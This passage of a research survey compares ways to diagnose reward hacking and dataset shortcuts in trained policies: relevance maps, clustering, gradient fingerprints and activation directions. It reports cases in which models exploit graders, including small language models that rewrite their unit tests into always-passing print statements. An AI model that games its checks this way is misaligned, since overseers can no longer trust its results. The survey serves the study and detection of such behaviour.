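|---|---|---|---|
| No change | March, as shown in the chart | 1.5 | 1 |
| Chart recoloured | April, as shown in the chart | 0.5 | 0 |
| Phrase deleted | March | 1 | 1 |

Recolouring the bars changes the answer to the new red bar and lowers both scores by 1, which reveals the dataset shortcut, but the phrase stays in the response. Deleting the phrase lowers only the grader's score, which reveals the exploit. The two failures appear in different tokens of the response, so they should have separate relevance maps. A map for "March" could show relevance on the red bar, while a map for the phrase would show relevance mostly on the preceding words.

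Making all the bars grey would be a weaker test than turning April's bar red. The policy might do worse on grey charts because they are unfamiliar, but if it changes its answer to April when that bar turns red, it is clearly following the colour.

Deleting the phrase also makes the response five words shorter. If the grader were a learned reward model that gave longer answers higher scores, the change in length could explain the lower score. Replacing the phrase with five neutral words would help rule that out.

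Such side effects are harder to avoid when another language model does the editing. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, give the example of a model that changes the tone of a response as instructed but also corrects its typos. They address this by rewriting twice. Suppose a response scores 5 and contains both the phrase, which adds 0.5 points, and a typo, which subtracts 0.5. The editor removes the phrase and corrects the typo, so the score stays at 5 and the phrase appears to have no effect. When the editor puts the phrase back, the typo remains corrected and the score rises to 5.5. The difference between the two rewritten versions is the phrase's true effect of 0.5 points. This works if the editor makes the same unintended changes in both directions, and if those changes affect the score independently of the phrase.

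If nobody knows which phrase to delete, a model can propose candidates. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained language models to explain why a text reward model preferred one response to another. It checked each explanation by adding the proposed behaviour to the lower-scoring response, which should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower its score. Even after the models were trained on the results of such checks, only 38 to 48 per cent of their explanations passed both tests. Many plausible explanations of a grader's preferences were therefore wrong, or at least not confirmed by the edits.

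He and colleagues used 50 pairs of responses to identify six possible exploits of one reward model, including padding, more assertive wording and precise statements of uncertainty. They added these behaviours to the worse responses in some of the model's training pairs so that it would learn not to reward them. Its accuracy on a test of resistance to reward hacking rose from 70.2 to 78.7 per cent. However, the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2 per cent, so most of the improvement may have come from additional training. They didn't train a policy against the reward model, so it is unclear which of the six exploits a policy would learn.

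Removing a known cue may also leave others in place. In two of the three preference collections that Li and colleagues used, the response marked as better was usually the longer one. After they balanced lengths in the test data, text-only reward models were almost as accurate as before, so the models must have learned other text patterns too.

### Comparing checkpoints

Maps from an earlier checkpoint can supply the variation that clustering needs. Suppose the SFT checkpoint in the example already named the red bar but used the phrase in only 50 of 1,000 responses. Pooling its responses with those of the final policy gives 1,050 with the phrase and 950 without it. Clustering can separate the two groups, as long as the maps also record which words of the response the relevance explains. The red-bar maps would look much the same at both checkpoints, which suggests that the shortcut came before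 the grader.

The new cluster could also reflect harmless changes in length or style. To check, the investigator can run both checkpoints on the same fixed responses, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did when they showed every Breakout checkpoint the same frames. Any difference in the maps must then come from the network. The investigator also needs maps of each checkpoint's own responses, because fixed responses can't show how often each checkpoint would write the phrase itself.

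Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, developed a formal version of this comparison for text models. Their method tries to reconstruct what training rewarded from the responses alone. If training maximises the reward while keeping the policy close to its starting point, the reward for a response $y$ to an input $x$ is

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{after}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{before}}(y \mid x)} + c(x),$$

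where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for moving away and $c(x)$ is the same for every response to $x$. If the phrase's probability rises from 0.05 to 0.95, the logarithm is about 2.9 for responses with the phrase and −2.9 for those without it. If the probability of naming the red bar stays the same, its logarithm is 0. The reconstructed reward would therefore include the phrase and leave out the inherited shortcut.

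But reinforcement learning may also strengthen the shortcut. Naming the red bar earns a point on 900 charts, so the policy may also name it more often on the other 100, where doing so earns nothing. The reconstructed reward would then wrongly include credit for those answers. Beigi and colleagues also acknowledge that different rewards can explain the same policy. Their method needs some known examples of hacked responses to identify exploits in the reconstructed reward, so it is better suited to investigating a suspected exploit than to finding a new one.

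Some graders make relevance maps from before and after training especially hard to compare. *Reward Design for Physical Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes one that rewards the policy for attending to the parts of an image that aren't white. Training with it could shift attention, and perhaps relevance, onto the bars of a chart without making the policy better at comparing them. A policy that looked only at the red bar could earn the full reward.

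Another approach is to change what the policy believes about the grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) trains text models on documents that describe what the grader rewards, then measures whether their behaviour follows. Two models that had already learned to reward hack were more sensitive to these beliefs than the original models. If the policy in the example stopped using the phrase after learning that graders penalise it, this would be good evidence that the phrase was aimed at the grader. If it carried on, the phrase could still be an exploit, because a policy can learn a narrow habit from its rewards without beliefs about where they come from.

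### The state of the evidence

A short literature search found no published study that runs all five comparisons on one policy. Michaud and colleagues mapped and edited the inputs of learned graders and trained policies on those graders, but did not map the policies. Lapuschkin and colleagues mapped policies but did not compare the maps with a grader's.

Yao and colleagues come closest for vision-language policies. They started from the same SFT model, changed both the grader and the data, and used an oracle to judge the results. For their smallest policy, the hacking rates were:

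| Grader | Original data | With ambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|
| Scores little beyond the choice to answer or refuse | 42.6% | 48.1% |
| Also compares the response with a reference answer | 25.5% | 30.6% |

The better grader lowered the rate by about 17 points with either dataset, which is good evidence that the original grader was a large part of the cause. The change to the data is less informative because it added difficult questions instead of breaking the link between a cue and the right answer, and because the two datasets had different test questions. The main experiments also don't examine which parts of the image the responses relied on.

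The easiest way to run the full set of comparisons would probably be to plant both flaws, as in the red-bar example. Xing and colleagues planted one flaw by pairing each robot camera with its own task. If researchers planted both a colour cue and a bonus for a phrase, they would know the right diagnosis in advance and could count how often each comparison produced it.

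## How often the methods find an unknown shortcut

Researchers have run experiments on image classifiers with deliberately planted flaws, usually one dataset shortcut at a time. The results vary widely with the type of cue and with whether the person looking for it knows what it is, so they can't be summarized as a single success rate.

### Planted signals in X-rays and dog pictures

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, consider an engineer who receives a finished X-ray classifier and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag. To recreate this situation, they trained classifiers to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and recognise ten breeds of dog. For each faulty classifier, they gave the training pictures of one label a text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred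 background.

A classifier doesn't necessarily learn a planted cue, so they also measured reliance on it. If $j$ is the label paired with the signal, the score is

$$P\left[\text{prediction is } j \text{ with the signal added} \mid \text{prediction was not } j \text{ without it}\right].$$

A model counted as faulty if this score was above 0.85 for one of the signals, and as normal if it was below 0.1 for every signal and label.

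They tested four ways to make heatmaps, all based on gradients: plain gradients, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over noisy copies of the picture, and guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network. The researchers compared maps using structural similarity, which is 1 for identical pictures and close to 0 for unrelated ones. They treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. There were three main measures:

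- The known-signal measure compares a faulty model's map with an ideal map that highlights only the signal. A high value is good.
- The cause-for-concern measure compares maps from a faulty and a normal model on pictures without the signal. A high value is bad, because nothing in the faulty model's maps would alert the engineer.
- The false-alarm measure compares maps from the two models on pictures with the signal. A high value is bad, because the engineer could blame a signal that the model doesn't use. A variant compares the normal model's map with the ideal one.

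The table shows how closely the maps matched the ideal map for the tag:

| Method | Hands, faulty | Hands, normal | Knees, faulty | Knees, normal | Dogs, faulty | Dogs, normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

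The faulty models' maps did highlight the tag, with similarities of 0.47 to 0.88. But the normal models' maps also highlighted it, with similarities of 0.41 to 0.81, although these models didn't use it. For the dogs, the plain gradient maps matched the ideal map better for normal models than for faulty ones. An engineer who blamed the tag after seeing one of these maps would often be wrong.

The blurred background was much harder to find. Even for an investigator who knew about it, the match with the ideal map was only 0.13 to 0.35.

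On pictures without the tag, the two models' maps had a similarity of 0.32 to 0.42 for three of the methods and 0.64 to 0.75 for guided backpropagation. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods do not reveal an unknown tag. The lower values mean the maps differed, but an engineer with only one model has no second map to compare. It would also help to know how similar the maps of two normal models are, since training from a different random starting point could change them.

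The study did not test LRP or SpRAy. Its closest test of clustering was a check on ACE, which cuts pictures into segments and groups similar ones. The cutting step isolated the tag in only 25 per cent of the examples and was ineffective for stripes and blur.

### Whether people rejected the faulty models

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to decide whether a dog classifier was ready for use. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned one randomly chosen group about possible false signals and left the others uninformed. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, one of two other kinds of explanation, or only the model's predictions. TCAV measures how sensitive a prediction is to a concept that the user specifies, such as "striped". Influence functions list the training pictures that most affected a prediction. The table gives the median recommendation,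 from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"):

| Explanation | Uninformed, normal model | Uninformed, faulty model | Warned, normal model | Warned, faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Participants who had not been warned did not conclusively reject the faulty model with any of the explanations. Among those who had been warned, only the TCAV group rejected it. This fits how TCAV works, because the user has to name a concept before testing it.

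The explanations still helped somewhat. Uninformed participants gave the faulty model a median of 3 with any explanation and 4 without one, a statistically significant difference. A 3 is the middle of the scale, so these participants had doubts but didn't reject the model. Those doubts could still be enough to prompt further tests. However, medians on a five-point scale are coarse, and warned participants who saw no explanations preferred the faulty model to the normal one, which is hard to explain except as noise.

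In a different user study, cited by Adebayo and colleagues, Alqaraawi and colleagues (2020) found that LRP maps improved people's understanding of an image classifier but did little to help them predict its output on new pictures.

### Information that people can't see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations may contain useful information even if people don't notice it. They replaced the human viewer with a second classifier, which receives one explanation and predicts whether the model behind it was faulty. The score is the share of correct predictions, so guessing gives 50 per cent.

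For each planted signal, they trained 100 faulty and 100 normal models on pictures of simple shapes. Explanations from 70 models of each kind served to train the second classifier, and the remaining 30 of each kind served to test it. The signals were a small square, a stripe, and noise across the whole picture. With Integrated Gradients, the second classifier achieved these scores:

| Collection and signal | All pictures | Pictures of other labels, without the signal |
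|---|---|---|
| dSprites, square | 79.9% | 59.0% |
| dSprites, stripe | 83.1% | 68.9% |
| dSprites, noise | 71.7% | 61.0% |
| 3dshapes, square | 100% | 100% |
| 3dshapes, stripe | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| 3dshapes, noise | 98.7% | 98.4% |

The last column is surprising because those pictures contain neither the signal nor the shape paired with it. Cardozo and colleagues also constructed ideal heatmaps for the stripe in dSprites. For pictures with neither the stripe nor its paired shape, the ideal maps are the same for faulty and normal models, and the second classifier scored 49.2 per cent on them. It did better on the real maps, so it must have used something other than relevance on the signal. It may have recognised side effects of training on altered pictures, which could help an investigator detect a faulty model but not identify the cue it uses.

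The second classifier also has an advantage over the engineer because it learns from 70 models with the same fault. A person looking at the map does not know the signal, but someone had to know it to train those models.

In their reply, Cardozo and colleagues make a stronger point about measurement. They tested the earlier known-signal measure on heatmaps of pure noise, which scored 0.965, almost as high as the ideal maps' 1.000. The second classifier separated the two clearly, at 51.2 per cent for noise and 82.3 per cent for the ideal maps. In Adebayo and colleagues' own experiments, the known-signal measure ranged from 0.13 to 0.88, so its scores weren't always near the top of the scale. But small differences in similarity, like some of those between their faulty and normal models, are weak evidence either way.

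### Maps that hardly depend on the model

Guided backpropagation's maps matched the tag best in all three of Adebayo and colleagues' tasks, but they also matched it best when the model didn't use the tag. An earlier study, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), suggests why. It proposed two tests of whether a map depends on what the model has learned.

The first test replaces the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting at the output. The map should change if it explains what the network learned. The second test trains the same kind of network on pictures with shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95 per cent of the labels. Its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels, because shuffling removes any real connection between the pictures and the labels.

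Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but guided backpropagation failed because its maps barely changed even when all the weights were random. The maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without training. A text tag has sharp edges, so a method that mainly finds edges would highlight it in any model.

When the researchers randomised the network, the signs of the scores from Integrated Gradients and input-times-gradient changed quickly, but the maps still showed the outline of a bird. Both methods multiply gradients by the pixel values or something close to them, so parts of the image remain visible in the map. A viewer could easily mistake this outline for evidence that the network recognised the bird.

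This result is relevant to LRP because its basic proportional rule can produce exactly the same map as input times gradient. Suppose that the network has no biases and uses ReLU, a function that sets negative sums to zero. Let $g_j$ be the gradient of the output with respect to neuron $j$, and suppose that the neuron's relevance is $R_j = a_j g_j$, which is true at the output. An active neuron's activation $a_j$ equals the sum of its inputs' contributions, so

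$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{a_j}\, a_j g_j = a_i \sum_j w_{ij}\, g_j = a_i g_i,$$

where the sum covers the active neurons. The same relationship therefore holds in every layer down to the pixels. Most real networks have biases, and many LRP maps use other rules, so the sanity checks don't settle how well LRP works in practice. They do give a reason to run the same checks on any LRP map before trusting it.

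*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the results of these tests depend on the images used. If an image contains a single object on an empty background, even a good method may highlight that object for both a trained and a random network. The paper therefore uses images with two objects, such as a digit and a geometric shape, and trains one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label, and its maps for the trained networks looked different from its maps for a random network. Guided backpropagation and plain gradients both passed the modified checks.

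The two results are compatible because guided backpropagation can select the right object when there is a clear choice, but can also highlight a sharp-edged tag that the model ignores. Passing one version of the test therefore does not show that a method will avoid false alarms on new pictures.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Even a map that depends on the model can fail to answer the investigator's question. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, study methods that are complete, which means that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on some baseline:

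$$\sum_j \Phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu}\, f(X).$$

Here $\Phi_j$ is the attribution of input $j$, and $\mu$ is the baseline, often a single black image. The methods must also be linear, meaning that if a model adds up a separate function of each input, each input's attribution depends only on that input's function. Two widely used methods, Integrated Gradients and SHAP, have both properties.

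A model with one input is enough to show the difficulty. Suppose that the input is the brightness of a watermark, the baseline is 0 and the current value is 0.8. Completeness alone then determines the attribution:

| Model | Score at 0 | Score at 0.8 | Attribution | Effect of a slightly brighter watermark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 2 | Score rises |
| B | 0 | 2 | 2 | Score falls |
| C | 0 | 2 | 2 | No change |
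| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | Score rises |

The first three models have the same attribution but respond differently to a small change. The fourth has an attribution of zero even though it is sensitive to the watermark. The attribution compares the current picture with a distant baseline, so it doesn't determine how a model responds to small changes in that picture.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose an investigator uses the attribution to decide whether a model responds to changes in a feature within some range. Let sensitivity be the probability of flagging a model that does respond, and specificity the probability of clearing one that doesn't, each for the least favourable model. If the class of possible models is moderately rich, as it is for ordinary neural networks, then

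$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

A coin toss would, on average, flag half of the models that respond and clear half of those that don't, and the investigator can't guarantee anything better than guessing. A rule guaranteed to flag at least 90 per cent of the models that respond can't be guaranteed to clear more than 10 per cent of those that don't.

This is a worst-case result, and the methods may work better on trained networks than on the models in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues retrained ten networks on each of several standard datasets and compared the attributions with the effect of changing one feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing. Gradients and two other local methods did better on some simple tabular datasets, but on images all five were about as good as guessing. But the image tests treated each pixel as a separate feature, and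 a source tag covers many pixels, so a method that ranks individual pixels poorly could still highlight the corner containing the tag.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to LRP, because an LRP map depends on both the function and how the network computes it. But the watermark example applies to any method to the extent that it preserves the total, since a single input must then receive the whole score.

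Bilodeau and colleagues instead recommend changing the feature many times and observing the output. This works well once there is a candidate feature, and Atrey and colleagues reached much the same conclusion about game-playing agents. It is less practical for finding a candidate, because a picture of 224 by 224 pixels has about 1.3 billion pairs of pixels, and a tag involves far more than two pixels. Using a fallible map to choose which region to edit first can still save a lot of work.

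*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a second theorem, that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof program Lean has checked a version of it. If the tallest bar in a chart is nearly always red, one model may rely on height and another, equally accurate, on colour. A ranking method must then change its ranking between the models, get one of them wrong, or leave the two cues tied, so it fails to be stable, faithful or complete, respectively. Knowing which cue one policy uses is therefore little help in predicting which cue the next training run will pick up.

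### SpRAy with groups of ten

Clustering could in principle help with false alarms, because it looks for patterns across many maps and doesn't rely on any one of them. Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy on nine versions of five image collections, using concept relevance propagation to make the maps. Each collection had a cue that the classifier could use instead of the intended feature:

- Squares: the brightness of the background, instead of the brightness of a small square
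- CelebA Smiling: how bold a watermark is, instead of whether the person is smiling
- CelebA Blond: the person's gender, instead of hair colour
- Camelyon17: a colour cast that differs between two hospitals, instead of signs of cancer
- Follicles: the size of an ovarian follicle, instead of its stage of development

The first four collections had two versions each, with 1,000 pictures per version. In the symmetric version, the cue matched the right label in 98 per cent of the pictures, which left 10 exceptions for each label. In the asymmetric version, only one label was so strongly linked to the cue, so there was one group of 10 exceptions. Follicles had a natural imbalance, with more than 100 pictures in its smallest group.

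The researchers used SpRAy to sort the pictures by cue. They obtained a full set of usable labels for only five of the nine versions. From the accuracies that they report, one can work out how well SpRAy found the exceptions:

| Version and exceptions | True number | Pictures SpRAy selected | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares symmetric, first label | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Squares symmetric, second label | 10 | 11 | 9 |
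| Squares asymmetric | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Smiling symmetric, not smiling | 10 | 30 | 6 |
| Smiling symmetric, smiling | 10 | 12 | 7 |
| Camelyon17 asymmetric | 10 | 11 | 9 |
| Follicles, early stage but large | 125 | 92 | 70 |
| Follicles, later stage but small | 114 | 145 | 92 |

The labels were nearly perfect only for Squares, where the cue is simple brightness. The other clusters contained more mistakes, and not only in small groups. In Camelyon17, SpRAy found 9 of the 10 exceptions, but for the other label, where the two colour casts were equally common, only 64.5 to 71.3 per cent of the pictures in each group were correct.

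The watermark result looks worst, since only 20 per cent of the 30 selected pictures had bold watermarks. That makes the selection a poor set of labels, but only 2 per cent of all the "not smiling" pictures had bold watermarks, so they were ten times as common in the selection. An investigator who looked through the 30 pictures might well notice the watermark. Delzer and Bender tested how well the methods label every picture that contains a cue, which is harder than finding the cue.

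In another respect, the researchers' test was easier than a real investigation. They tried many settings and judged the clusters already knowing the cue, and they doubt that someone who didn't know it could reproduce the results. The result of five out of nine therefore doesn't estimate how often SpRAy would find an unknown shortcut.

### Why the clustering failed

Standard programs for drawing the cluster boundaries almost never produced usable labels, though one of them, DBSCAN, occasionally worked. The programs probably failed because the groups differed so much in size. The researchers instead projected the maps onto two dimensions and outlined the clusters by hand. UMAP, one of the projection techniques, separated the groups sharply but tended to break the largest group into several pieces, which someone could mistake for several strategies.

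The most important setting was the layer from which the researchers took the relevance. For Squares, a middle layer separated dark and bright backgrounds better than a late one, but late layers usually worked best for the other collections. The researchers found the right layer by inspecting the results for each candidate, which is much harder without knowing what the clusters should show.

In CelebA, maps that made sense to a person often failed to form useful clusters, while less readable maps of Squares clustered well. Success seems to depend on whether maps within a group resemble one another and differ from those of other groups, and ten varied photographs of faces may not have enough in common.

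SpRAy also found cues that the researchers had not planned to test. In Camelyon17, it grouped pictures with a black bar across them, which by chance all had the same label. In CelebA Blond, it often grouped people by background colour instead of by gender. It may be wrong to count these clusters as failures, because the classifier may have used the bar or the background. The classifier for the symmetric version of Blond still recognised 38.2 per cent of its worst group, so gender was not its only cue.

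That explanation doesn't apply to the asymmetric version of Smiling. The classifier got only 1 per cent of the exceptions right, which suggests that it relied heavily on the watermark, yet the researchers couldn't obtain usable clusters. Lapuschkin and colleagues' horse pictures were easier because the source tag was either present or absent, whereas every picture in Smiling had a watermark and only its boldness varied.

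### Corrections based on explanations

Despite these problems, explanations helped repair the classifiers. Delzer and Bender compared three correction methods that use explanations with two that don't, Group DRO and deep feature reweighting. Group DRO trains the network to do better on its weakest groups, and deep feature reweighting retrains only the last layer on equal numbers of pictures from each group. The table gives accuracy averaged across the groups, so small groups count as much as large ones. Methods that need to know each picture's group received the true labels.

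| Version | Uncorrected | Best without explanations | Best with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares symmetric | 51.1% | 61.3% | 94.5% |
| Squares asymmetric | 68.1% | 77.1% | 92.4% |
| Smiling symmetric | 51.3% | 57.5% | 79.6% |
| Smiling asymmetric | 59.4% | 64.0% | 86.6% |
| Blond symmetric | 72.7% | 73.1% | 79.1% |
| Blond asymmetric | 76.2% | 77.2% | 87.2% |
| Camelyon17 symmetric | 55.3% | 72.6% | 81.3% |
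| Camelyon17 asymmetric | 75.4% | 81.8% | 81.5% |
| Follicles | 72.5% | 82.7% | 83.9% |

Methods based on explanations did best on eight of the nine versions. The most successful, counterfactual knowledge distillation, came first on six, but it uses neither relevance maps nor SpRAy. It edits a picture until the classifier changes its answer. For example, a classifier might change its label for a face from "not smiling" to "smiling" when the edit makes a watermark bolder but leaves the mouth the same. A teacher sees that the person still isn't smiling, so the method adds the edited picture to the training data with the label "not smiling". This exposes the shortcut and supplies an example that contradicts it.

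The comparison probably makes this method look somewhat better than it is. A model trained on balanced data stood in for a human expert as the teacher, and it had information that the other methods lacked. Bender also helped develop the method, so a test by an unrelated group would be useful. The method brought no improvement on the asymmetric version of Camelyon17, and the researchers couldn't tell why because judging the edited tissue images requires expertise in pathology.

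Two of the other methods estimate a direction in the network's activations that represents the cue. One then removes that direction, and the other penalises the network for using it. With labels from SpRAy's clusters instead of the true ones, the penalty method's accuracy on Follicles fell from 79.8 to 68.8 per cent, below that of the uncorrected classifier. Removing the direction worked better with SpRAy's labels than with the true ones (78.3 against 76.6 per cent), but this is more likely to be luck than a benefit of wrong labels. For most datasets, the data used to choose settings contained only two pictures from each small group, so chance strongly affected the results.

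*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason to edit pictures. Attribution maps can miss a model's sensitivity to an object's size or position, or to the colours of the whole picture, and they can't highlight something that is absent. Edited pictures can show all of these.

### Which results should carry over to policies

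The difficulty with blur probably also applies to policies, because many cues that matter for them have no clear location. In Xing and colleagues' robot experiment, the camera's position affected the whole picture. Grader exploits can also lack a clear location. If a learned grader gives higher scores to long answers or a confident tone, no single word is responsible, and a map would spread the relevance over the whole response. Deliberate edits, such as shortening the answer without changing what it says, would be more informative.

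Relevance maps should also produce false alarms for vision-language policies. A normal policy's map may show high relevance on a logo only because the logo has sharp edges or unusual colours. Investigators could estimate how often this happens by making the same maps for a policy they know ignores the logo.

A vision-language policy can answer different questions about the same picture, which makes one check of attribution methods easier than it is with classifiers. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* needed separate networks to compare naming digits with naming shapes. With a policy, an investigator can show a chart whose title names the year, then ask for the year and for the tallest bar. If both answers are right, and changing the title or the bars confirms that the policy read them, the attribution maps for the two questions should differ. If they look the same, the attribution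 method is probably unsuitable.

Cardozo and colleagues' approach would be expensive to repeat because it needs many policies with a known flaw. It might be affordable for small policies with planted flaws, but a detector trained on those may not work on a large policy with a flaw that nobody planted.

Small groups may be less of a problem when the shortcut is a grader exploit. At the hacking rates Yao and colleagues measured with their first two graders, a sample of 1,000 responses would contain 119 to 426 cases of hacking, far more than the 10 exceptions in most of Delzer and Bender's datasets. But those cases may involve several different exploits, so some clusters could still be small.

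As an exploit spreads, the responses without it become the small group. If 99 per cent of responses contain a rewarded phrase, a sample of 1,000 has only about 10 without it. An investigator could sample 10,000 responses to get about 100 without the phrase, but the ratio would still be 99 to 1, and Delzer and Bender suspect that unequal group sizes cause problems as well as small groups. Adding responses from an earlier checkpoint would change the ratio. An investigator could also plant a phrase, save checkpoints as its use rises from 1 to 99 per cent, and test at which ratios SpRAy can still separate responses with the phrase from those without it.

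## Evidence from training updates and internal activations

Besides making relevance maps, an investigator can examine a model's activations as it responds or the changes training made to its weights. In 2026, several groups used such evidence to detect reward hacking, nearly always in small models that handle only text or code.

Activations and gradients from a single checkpoint can't always show what caused a failure. Two policies with identical weights have identical activations and gradients on the same input, even if one was trained with a flawed grader and the other on flawed data. A method that examines a single checkpoint can therefore tell the two failures apart only if they tend to change the weights in different ways. Most experiments don't test this, because they compare a failing policy with a sound one rather than with one that fails for another reason.

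### Gradient fingerprints

Two responses may read alike although one copies a leaked answer and the other works it out. Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, try to tell them apart by asking how the policy's weights would have to change to make each response more likely. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ with tokens $y_t$, they start from the loss

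$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Their method, GRIFT, turns the gradient of this loss into a fingerprint:

1. Choose the five layers whose activations differ most from those of the layer before.
2. Add a small set of extra weights to these layers and compute the gradient for those weights only.
3. Multiply the gradient by a fixed random matrix, which compresses it to 1,024 numbers.
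4. Scale the result to length 1, so that only its direction matters.

A response's gradient might reveal the strategy behind it. Suppose a policy's score for an answer is $a_h x_h + a_c x_c$, where $x_h$ is the strength of a hint, $x_c$ is the strength of a calculation, and $a_h$ and $a_c$ are weights. The gradient of the score with respect to the weights is $(x_h, x_c)$, and scaling it to unit length gives the response's fingerprint. A response with a strong hint and a weak calculation, $(2, 0.5)$, has the fingerprint $(0.97, 0.24)$, and a response with the strengths reversed has $(0.24, 0.97)$.

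A standard clustering program, k-means, then divides the fingerprints into two groups. A judge reads the 16 responses closest to the centre of each group and decides which group is hacking. In the experiments, a language model took the place of a human expert and wasn't told what the loophole was. If $d_{\text{hack}}$ and $d_{\text{ok}}$ are a fingerprint's squared distances from the two centres, its hacking score is

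$$S = \frac{e^{-d_{\text{hack}}}}{e^{-d_{\text{hack}}} + e^{-d_{\text{ok}}}}.$$

The GRIFT experiments covered three tasks. In math problems from BigMath, the prompt leaked the right answer disguised as a problem number. Coding problems from APPS had a similar leak. AR-LSAT, a set of multiple-choice logic questions, had no leak, but a policy could earn the reward by guessing. For the first two tasks, a response counted as hacking if it was right with the leaked answer but wrong when that answer was replaced with an incorrect one. For AR-LSAT, GPT-5 judged whether the reasoning was sound.

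They report F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. GRIFT scored about 0.8 on AR-LSAT and on code. TRACE, which cuts the explanation short to see how early the policy can give a rewarded answer, scored about 0.6 on both. A language model that simply read the explanations scored about 0.4 and 0.1. On BigMath, the researchers also clustered the policy's activations and a numerical summary of the text:

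| Training step | GRIFT | Activations | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| 15 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

By step 20, 92 per cent of responses exploited the grader, and k-means tends to split such a lopsided set too evenly. GRIFT therefore fails when a policy uses one strategy almost all the time, and SpRAy is likely to fail in the same case.

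The F1 scores also depend on how common hacking is. In one set of AR-LSAT responses from step 5, 226 were hacking and 32 were not. Flagging all of them would give an F1 of 0.93 for hacking, so GRIFT's lead over other methods on the same responses is more informative than its absolute score. The groups were also less pure than they looked to the judge. On code, the judge classed 94 to 100 per cent of the responses it read from the better group as honest, but tests with wrong hints put the share at 55 to 59 per cent. (In the other group it was about 9 per cent.)

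A detection by GRIFT does not show whether the model exploited the grader or used a dataset shortcut. The researchers count flawed answer checkers, hints in the training data and small sets of possible answers all as sources of reward hacking, but tested only the last two. The fingerprint's formula includes neither the grader's score nor the training data.

One of their control runs is more informative about the cause. A policy trained on BigMath without the leak solved 48.4 per cent of the test problems honestly, compared with 5.7 per cent for one trained with the leak. Cleaning the data removed the failure, so the failure was a dataset shortcut. If the designers also wanted honest reasoning, the answer checker was flawed too, because it accepted copied answers.

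GRIFT can still help with the repair. The researchers took a checkpoint that solved 30.5 per cent of the problems honestly and fine-tuned it on its own correct responses. The figure rose to 32.0 per cent when they chose these responses at random and to 37.1 per cent when they used GRIFT to choose them. On code, random selection lowered honest success from 19.6 to 15.9 per cent, while GRIFT raised it to 23.3 per cent.

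### A shortcut direction in activations

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) studied a much clearer case of grader exploitation. They trained two small language models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on LeetCode problems and let them rewrite the function that tested their code. A program earned 0.5 points if it compiled and another 3 if it passed every test.

The models tried to rewrite the tests from the start, but their own programs failed the first tests they wrote. After about 10 steps they mostly went back to solving the problems, with little success. After about 25 steps they began rewriting the tests again, replacing them with print statements that always passed. This pattern recurred with five random seeds. On easier problems, where honest attempts received more reward, Phi-4-mini never went back to hacking.

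To see what happened inside the models, Wu and Tang wrote 80 pairs of sentences about matters other than programming. In one pair, the first sentence describes closing support tickets without fixing anything because the metric counts closures, and the second describes fixing the problem properly. They used 60 pairs to compute a direction in the activations,

$$d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_i^{+} - h_i^{-}\right),$$

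where $h_i^+$ and $h_i^-$ are the activations at the last token of the two sentences. On the 20 remaining pairs, the shortcut sentence always scored higher along $d$. The direction hardly changed during reinforcement learning, so the same $d$ could score responses from every checkpoint.

Scores along $d$ rose with the rate of hacking and stayed flat in models that couldn't edit the tests. They separated hacking from other responses with an AUROC of 0.970, compared with 0.51 to 0.57 for directions for verbosity, formality and code style. Directions for deception and evaluation awareness tracked hacking less closely than $d$ did.

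Wu and Tang then used the scores to change the training reward. If $z$ is the number of standard deviations by which a response's score exceeds its group's average, a positive $z$ changes the reward to

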